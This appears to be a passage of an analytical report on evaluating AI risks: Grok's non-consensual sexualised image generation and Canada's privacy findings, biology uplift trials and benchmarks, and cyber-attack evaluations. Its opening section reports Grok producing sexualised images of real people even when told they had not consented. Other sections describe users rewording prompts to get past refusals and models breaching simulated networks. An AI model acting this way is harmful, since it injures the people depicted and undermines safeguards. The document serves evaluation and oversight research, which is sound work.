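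Nine Reuters journalists tested the fixes by giving Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Using their own photos solved the problem of consent. *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes complied even when told that the person had not consented. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the journalists had warned Grok about the person in the photo.

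They repeated the test on 27 and 28 January. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary of the coverage, gives the second result as 29 of 43 (67%) and adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. The drop from 82% to 67% could well be due to chance in samples this small. The refusals are more informative because they show that a chatbot can turn such requests down.

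AI Forensics found that sexualised images made up less than 10% of everything @Grok posted publicly, including harmless pictures. In almost the same week, Reuters found that Grok complied with 82% of deliberate requests for sexualised images. X's announced block covered public posts, but Grok's private chat still produced forbidden content, according to Particle.news. The same summary says that MediaNama saw the public account still undressing women in users' photos. A regulator who saw only AI Forensics' public sample would have concluded that X had nearly solved the problem.

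### What xAI assessed before launch

Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January 2026 and published the findings on 11 June. The findings, titled *Commissioner-initiated complaints* (2026), cover both xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, and assess whether they obeyed PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for private companies.

Both companies pointed to privacy impact assessments, which are written reviews of how a product might affect people's privacy. X Corp. had reviewed Aurora, the image model that Grok used from December 2024. xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in July 2025. The new model was better at preserving the face in an edited photo, which also makes a fake more harmful. X Corp. did not update its review until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had reviewed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account processed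 no new data and only gave users another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed, because @Grok publishes its images to everyone who can see the thread.

xAI's review did mention that someone might use the system to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Its answer, apart from the existing safeguards, was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in, so that misuse would more often come from an account that xAI could ban. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

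The companies also described keyword filters, content moderation, checks against databases of known child abuse images, and a security assessment that X Corp. said it did when it integrated Grok. The findings include no result from a pre-launch test of how often Grok would undress a person on request. xAI may have run such a test, but it didn't cite a result in its defence. Nine people using their own photographs produced a figure in a few days, so a lack of resources was not the obstacle.

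The Commissioner concluded that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would find inappropriate. The companies had argued that users were responsible for what they made. The Commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and made it available as a business.

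The Commissioner also found the response too slow, because more than ten days passed between the crisis protocol of 28 December and the technical fixes. X Corp. said its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but it did not give the starting number. For Grok's separate app and website, xAI supplied no figures on effectiveness and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made there, so it could not tell whether any fix had worked.

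The companies rejected the conclusions and declined to suspend Grok Imagine, but promised quarterly reports with evidence and an annual outside audit. The Commissioner recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. The Commissioner could not force a suspension because current law gives the office no power to issue orders, according to its news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

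### Ordinary users, acting in public

xAI's review pictured a few bad actors who would prefer to stay anonymous. Limiting requests from people who were not logged in makes sense against them. It did nothing about people who logged in to X and made their requests under their own accounts, where anyone could read them.

The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, fewer than two and a half each on average. The sample was incomplete, so the true number per user was higher, but the images don't appear to be the work of a small group. More than 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the author of the original post. These posts include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but they show how normal it had become to use Grok under someone else's post.

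The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words. Some certainly did, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough, and the most common words in Bouchaud's collection of image requests included "put", "remove" and "bikini". A red team that focused on elaborate attacks could have missed the main problem.

Measuring uplift would not have given much warning either. "Nudifying" apps already existed, so an evaluator who asked whether Grok let people do something new could reasonably have answered no. Grok added convenience and an audience. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

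Users had been able to edit images through @Grok since about April 2025, months before the surge. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, and on 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. AI Forensics saw requests to undress people rising throughout December, so it is hard to say how much either event contributed. A test in April could have shown that Grok would undress people, but not how many users would ask it to eight months later, after the new button and Musk's post. A threat model for a product like this needs an estimate of demand, revised whenever the product changes.

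### A low failure rate at high volume

The number of harmful images that get out is roughly

*requests × share of requests that are harmful × share of harmful requests that the safeguards miss.*

Most safety tests measure only the last term. Suppose Grok's filters had matched Sora's, which caught 98.4% of sexual content with a real person's likeness. On the Times's estimate, the first two terms come to about 1.8 million images in nine days. The filters would have missed 1.6% of them, or about 28,800 images (3,200 a day). A miss rate that looks excellent in a system card would therefore have let through, in nine days, two-thirds as many fakes as Mr. Deepfakes hosted at its peak, although these would have been still images, not videos.

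Many people would give up after a refusal, which would lower the number, but others would try again. If everyone made three attempts, each with an independent 1.6% chance of success, 4.7% would get an image, or about 85,000 people. Real attempts are not independent, because people change the wording after a refusal, as NewsGuard's analysts did with some success.

Keeping the total below 100 images in nine days would require filters that catch about 99.994% of harmful requests. To show that a filter is that good, a tester would need to run about 54,000 harmful cases without a miss, by the same 3/*n* rule that applied to GPT-4o's voice classifier. OpenAI had thousands of prompts for all its categories combined.

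Stricter filters also block more harmless pictures. At Sora's false alarm rate of 2.4% for this category, the filters would have stopped about 62,000 of the other 2.6 million Grok images.

So it is often better to reduce the first two terms. OpenAI did this by restricting uploads of pictures of real people, which probably protected people from Grok-style abuse more than the safeguards behind the 98.4% figure did. Request limits and an alarm that goes off when the number of images jumps fourteenfold can also help. Speed mattered as much as accuracy here, because Grok was posting almost half a million images a day while xAI worked on its fixes.

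### When the test is a crime

Reuters could test Grok on adults because its journalists volunteered their own photos. Nobody can consent to the equivalent test for child abuse imagery. British law prohibits making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, so a tester who got a model to produce one would have made an illegal image.

To measure Sora's filters, OpenAI had an unrestricted model produce unsafe videos, then checked how many the filters caught. Using this method for child abuse imagery would be a crime, because it requires producing the imagery. This may be why the Sora system card has no score for child safety, although OpenAI gave no reason.

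The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods" instead. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* does not list these methods. A developer could, for example, disconnect the image generator and check that the model refuses the written request, or test separately whether the model will draw nude adults and clothed children. Neither test would show what the whole system does when a determined user gets past the first filter. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are also legally blocked, or at significant legal risk, when they test for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

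The British government's answer is to authorise selected testers. It proposed the change in November 2025, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create prohibited material. Section 112 lists the offences covered, including those on indecent images of children, extreme pornography and faked intimate images of adults. The regulations may attach conditions and fees, and may make it a crime to break the conditions.

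Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only create the power to make regulations. Before anyone can use the defence, ministers have to write the regulations, Parliament has to approve them, and the Secretary of State has to authorise particular testers. AISI expects a small number of organisations to qualify, including AI developers and charities, and is helping to design rules that prevent leaks and protect the people who have to look at the material. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until they do, a developer in Britain that ran a test like OpenAI's on child abuse imagery would still risk prosecution.

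Even a working scheme would cover only part of the problem, because offenders can download models with public weights, adapt them and run them on their own computers, where the original developer's filters no longer apply. AISI accepts that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent this.

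## Help in the biology laboratory: from question sets to a controlled trial

Virologists developing a vaccine use many of the laboratory methods that an attacker would need to make a dangerous virus, so a model that gives good advice on those methods could help either of them. Evaluators first tested this advice mainly by asking models questions, and by the summer of 2025 models had beaten most experts on those questions. That summer, a research group had 153 beginners work in a real laboratory, about half with AI and half without. The beginners with AI completed the main laboratory work no more often than those without it.

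### Better than 94% of virologists

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems they had had in their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image, because virologists often have to judge by eye how an experiment is going.

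*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the test, describes its format. To get a question right, the model must pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten, without including a false one. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 questions with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Human experts answered in the same format, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except AI or a colleague. SecureBio gave each expert only questions from the areas they had named as their strengths.

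The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

Virologists could score 22.1% without misjudging four experiments in five, because getting one statement wrong loses the whole question and the answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models are good at it because they have learned from what many specialists wrote. That is plausible, but it makes the models' higher scores less impressive. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues, which the rules forbade. SecureBio also found a few questions on which the models consistently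 disagreed with the key, and it is not clear that the key is right in those cases.

AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* took the results as a sign that AI had surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The first conclusion is fairly close to the scores, but the second assumes that an amateur could ask the right question and then carry out the answer. SecureBio accepted that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argued that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves could bring a beginner to the point of needing an expert. The test did not measure whether the beginner could then do the work, because it involved no laboratory work. SecureBio said that studies in real laboratories would follow.

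Developers don't always run the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the text part of a 279-question version. It leaves out the 172 questions (62%) that need images and warns readers not to apply the score to the full test. Such a score is a poor guide to whether a model can diagnose a failing experiment from a photograph.

### 153 beginners and 39 sessions

The research group Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised controlled trial of its kind. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

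Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The internet group could run searches, watch videos and read forums, but software blocked all known AI tools. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including models released during the trial. Both groups worked in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

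The developers' safety classifiers were off. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help people, with little interference from safeguards.

The work consisted of five tasks, modelled on the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. Measure small volumes of liquid accurately.
2. Keep human cells alive and growing.
3. Assemble pieces of DNA.
4. Produce a harmless virus.
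5. Measure an amount of RNA.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried a product from one stage to the next.

Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed tasks 2, 3 and 4. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together, and the staff who judged them did not know which group a sample came from. These precautions matter because part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and employees of several developers helped with the design. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority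 over the study.

### What happened

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. This significant result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and the people who attended that many sessions are not a purely random sample. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

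Completion is a crude measure, since someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided tasks 2 to 5 into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

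Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were also compatible with about a quarter fewer successes, or with more than two and a half times as many. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the result they had registered in advance.

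### How little nine completions can settle

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so, or about 14 and 31 people. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With 75 people per group, the planning figures gave the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real. Power falls quickly when successes are rare, because a few lucky or unlucky participants can then hide the effect.

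The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with AI. The value of *z₁* depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and *z₂* depends on the power they want. The trial used a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an improvement, so *z₁* is 1.645. For 80% power, *z₂* is 0.842. Suppose AI doubled completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Then

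*n = 2.487² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250.*

A trial would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase on the core sequence would take about 1,180 per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is slightly less than a doubling of the completion rate.

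The trial therefore can't rule out the 2.15-fold gain it was designed to find, because the 95% range for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. It was more informative about the absolute rate, as four completions in 77 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters expected with AI. Eight weeks with the leading models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent at the full sequence.

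Even that finding applies to an unusual situation. The tasks were easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly. But participants also had fixed hours, a deadline and no one to ask, which made the tasks harder. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Future trials have good reason to measure each step, because doing so gets more information from the same number of people. It doesn't fully replace measuring completion, since an unfinished virus can't harm anyone. But partial progress still matters, because someone who gets further in eight weeks may well finish if given sixteen.

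### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words, may explain why models that outscored virologists helped beginners so little. Written advice conveys such skill badly, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

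Another explanation is that people used the models poorly. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, so they missed the kind of help that most of the virology questions test. However, neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success at growing cells. People may upload more images when an experiment is going badly, which could hide any benefit from the images. The AI users' confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

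A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examines the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing anything by hand. This choice requires only information and computing, so a good model should be able to make it.

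The original coding overstated how many people in the AI group had good plans. It recorded that 60 members asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, which looked like a failure of hand skills. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, with the right ones among them. The reanalysis team read the laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces people had actually used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, including the four already counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench.

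| Members of the AI group who asked for materials | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Had a plan that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The original coding did not check the method, so its middle row may include a few unworkable plans. Even so, the reanalysis makes a large difference. Bad plans now account for 31 of the 48 failures, up from four, and the success rate at the bench rises from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%).

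Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as a possible upper value, because the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. If everyone who asked for materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have made the DNA, roughly twice as many as did. The real number would probably be lower, because those who picked the right pieces may have been more careful in general.

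The problems with the plans came partly from the models. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the 2025 models performed badly when prompts were poorly written, which is consistent with the AI group falling behind only at the final step of this same task. According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger gain.

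That is still a prediction. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so much of the difficulty would remain even with better advice. The counts also cover only the AI group, and the gain from better advice depends on how that group would do compared with the internet group. SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. The notebooks are strong evidence about what went wrong in 2025, but finding out what beginners would do with a 2026 model requires a new trial.

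### Four times as accurate on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested novices on biology problems that don't require a laboratory. The models were from about the same period and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most did one task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

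Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three.

The lower end of that range lies just above 2.62, the upper end of Active Site's pooled estimate. The first ratio compares correct answers and Active Site's compares completed laboratory tasks, but the contrast makes sense. On a computer, a participant can finish the task by copying the model's answer, while in a laboratory the participant still has to carry out the work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so in those cases the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. The ratio of 4.16 therefore depends mostly on how much better a model is than a web search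 at hard biology questions.

It is also relative to a low baseline. If novices get 5% of the questions right without AI and 20% with it, they are four times as accurate but still get 80% wrong. The comparison with experts has a weakness too, because the experts had at most half an hour per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The study had 57 participants, but the results on written questions came from ten of them. Some participants across the two groups had experience of testing language models, and a few found test questions online.

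In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Active Site's trial did not test safeguards because the safety classifiers were off.

Tests on paper have already influenced release decisions. Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The gain in those trials contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They also report that earlier uplift studies had groups as small as eight to ten people, so a developer may be acting on a result that a few unusual participants could have produced. It is reasonable to add protection in response to such a result, but removing protection on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

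### From the Los Alamos pilot to robot laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a pilot study in a working laboratory before the Active Site results appeared. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research budget and that OpenAI provided the versions of ChatGPT used in it. The researchers decided against formal hypothesis testing.

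Ten participants were too few to split into two groups and reliably detect even a large effect. Suppose five people had worked with AI and five without, and three had succeeded with AI and none without. If AI made no difference, a result at least that favourable to it would have an 8.3% probability under a one-sided exact test, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

Another way to separate advice from hand skills is to have machines do the lab work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam. Its organisers connected seven models to automated laboratories. The models proposed mixtures, machines made them and sensors sent back the measurements. Most tasks involved simple chemistry, such as matching a target colour. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on finding good mixtures in a simulation and 16.46 with real equipment.

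A novice's poor lab technique cannot explain that drop. Real equipment has noise and faults, and the models did not always respond to them sensibly. In one run, Claude worked out that something in the system had changed but kept using measurements from before the change. Part of the gap between knowing and doing therefore comes from how a model responds to messy results, which a question with a tidy description of the experiment would not test.

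### Raw laboratory images

*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of messy results that OpenAI released on 6 November 2026. Its 100 routine tasks use raw data from experiments. Earlier benchmarks often used images from scientific papers, which authors choose because they show a result clearly. A struggling beginner would instead upload an everyday photograph, which may be blurred, ambiguous or the record of a failed experiment.

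DeepTech reports that OpenAI built the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include pictures of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. A model has to interpret the data, notice mistakes and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

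That is rapid progress, but the mistakes were basic. In one task, Astra correctly saw two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples and chose the wrong colony. In another, its colony count was about 12% too high. It had missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. Because these errors partly cancel out, it had misread more of the plate than the 12% suggests.

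An expert might catch such a mistake by looking at the plate again, but a beginner who relies on the model could spend days working with the wrong colony. The benchmark grades the model's answers and includes no people, so it can't show how often either would happen.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, points to a related weakness. It gave AI agents real records from 20 points at which a laboratory had to decide what to do next, then compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The laboratory's decision was not necessarily the only good one, so the scores may understate the agents' judgement. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they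 had the knowledge they needed. Most beginners, unlike trained scientists, could not supply that hint.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether a study of beginners tests the right people. The argument for studying beginners is that there are far more of them than experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million people would have 300 potential attackers, while a group of 200,000 people with biology doctorates would have an average of 0.2. Experts would be the greater danger only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed, or could do correspondingly more damage.

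Those who worry more about experts reply that 1,500 is not an absurd figure when a beginner's chance of success is close to zero. They also note that people with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and that a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they count against the assumption that training makes no difference to who attempts an attack.

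Trained people will probably benefit from a new model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can reject a bad answer. If a developer waits for beginners to succeed in a trial, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for some time before it finds out.

An expert who could already make a weapon gains little from AI, however dangerous that person is. Decisions about a model should depend on how much it adds to a person's abilities, multiplied by the number of people who gain that much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that the gain may depend on a user's starting expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or plant biologist might therefore gain more than a virologist or a student of English. Profiles of possible attackers need to include experts in these neighbouring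 fields.

Some developers do test experts, though only on written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates and 50 students, giving some in each group GPT-4 and the rest only the internet. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy and the students 0.25 higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. By late 2025 the effects were larger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that experts did 1.97 times as well with the model on a task about reconstructing a virus. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that 33 doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, a significant difference, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

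These results support the view that experts benefit from using models, and benefit more as models improve. But as in Zhang and colleagues' study, graders marked written answers and nobody had to make the plan work. Some evidence from real laboratories indicates that models can help trained scientists. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient. This is not an estimate of uplift, because there was no comparison group of scientists working on the same problem without AI. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts do laboratory work.

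Active Site's data can't fill the gap. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' performance in growing cells. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the comparison was mostly among people with little experience.

The most useful next trial would probably recruit people with intermediate experience, such as biology graduates with some laboratory practice but no training in virology. There are far more of them than virologists, and they already have some of the hand skills whose absence held back the 2025 participants. Wrong or missing information is therefore more likely to stop them, and newer models seem to have improved most at supplying the correct information.

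Such people differ more in skill than beginners do, which makes two randomly chosen groups harder to compare. Researchers could have each person do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each participant's two results would make differences in skill between people matter much less, so the trial could be smaller. However, people learn from the first task, and a participant who spends the first month working with a model will use some of what they learned from it in the month without it.

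## Hacking: from puzzles to simulated networks

Unlike laboratory work, hacking happens on computers, so a model can do all of it. Evaluators can also see whether an attack succeeded without recruiting anyone. Evaluators began with questions and small puzzles and now build simulated company networks for models to attack. On 1 December 2026, AISI, the British government's AI testing body, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network it had built.

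### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of knowledge questions, such as how a type of attack works or what a piece of code does. They are easy to run and mark, but they don't require the model to act on its answers.

In capture-the-flag puzzles of the kind Gekker and colleagues describe, the model exploits a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading is easy because the model either submits the right text or does not. But somebody put the weakness there, and the model starts with the information that it exists, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw.

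Other tests use real software. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, asks the models to find unreported weaknesses in real programs and devices. This is much closer to what an attacker does, but the tester still chooses the target, and finding a weakness is only one part of an attack.

Simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps together. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts both attacks with access to the network.

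| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Give a correct answer | Carrying out any part of an attack |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Exploit a planted weakness in a small system | Working out whether there is a weakness, and linking several steps |
| Flaws in real software | Find a weakness nobody has reported | Reaching a victim who uses the software, and profiting from the access |
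| Simulated networks | Move through a network to a set goal | Usually defenders, ordinary users and the choice of victim |

AISI acknowledged that its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. If each step of a 32-step attack had an independent 5% chance of alerting a security team that would stop it, even a model that performed every step perfectly would have only a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of getting through unnoticed. With a 1% chance of an alert per step, that would rise to about 72%. A model with a perfect score on an undefended network could therefore have very different chances of success against a real target, depending on how carefully it works and whether anybody is watching.

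Simulated networks also lack noise, meaning the old machines, forgotten accounts and everyday traffic of a real company. Noise makes it harder to find a way through, but it also creates more openings, so its absence can bias the result either way.

The tests look too reassuring because they leave out the choice of target. Each test gives a model one network to break into, and the model passes or fails. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try hundreds and needs only one to be careless. At a success rate of 1% per company, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one break-in.

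### How the easier tests wore out

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By the time of the report, they completed 50%. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

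Models were soon solving most expert-level tasks too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no model could solve one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, and about 93% of the easier practitioner-level tasks. Public benchmarks became too easy even sooner. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that his team considered those tests "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells hacking agents, so Slater has a reason to say this, but AISI's private tests show much the same thing.

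AISI's other main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's figures for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

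Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, roughly half a year after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

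It also could not measure the new models' horizons, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Six tasks are too few to establish even 80% reliability at that length, since a model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving six picked at random. To rule out a true rate below 80%, a model would have to solve 14 tasks without a failure.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit allows a fair comparison of old and new models, but it also means that the published horizons understate what an attacker using more tokens would achieve. On the simulated networks, AISI found that results kept improving as the amount of computing increased, with no plateau.

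### Real software lasts longer

Benchmarks built on real flaws also become outdated, because developers publish and fix the flaws and later models learn from the descriptions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives OpenAI's own example, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a new version that used flaws from the previous three months.

Memory probably explains some of that drop. Newer flaws may also be harder, if people and programs had already found the easy ones. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing an older model on both versions, provided its training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did worse on the new version, the new flaws would have to be harder.

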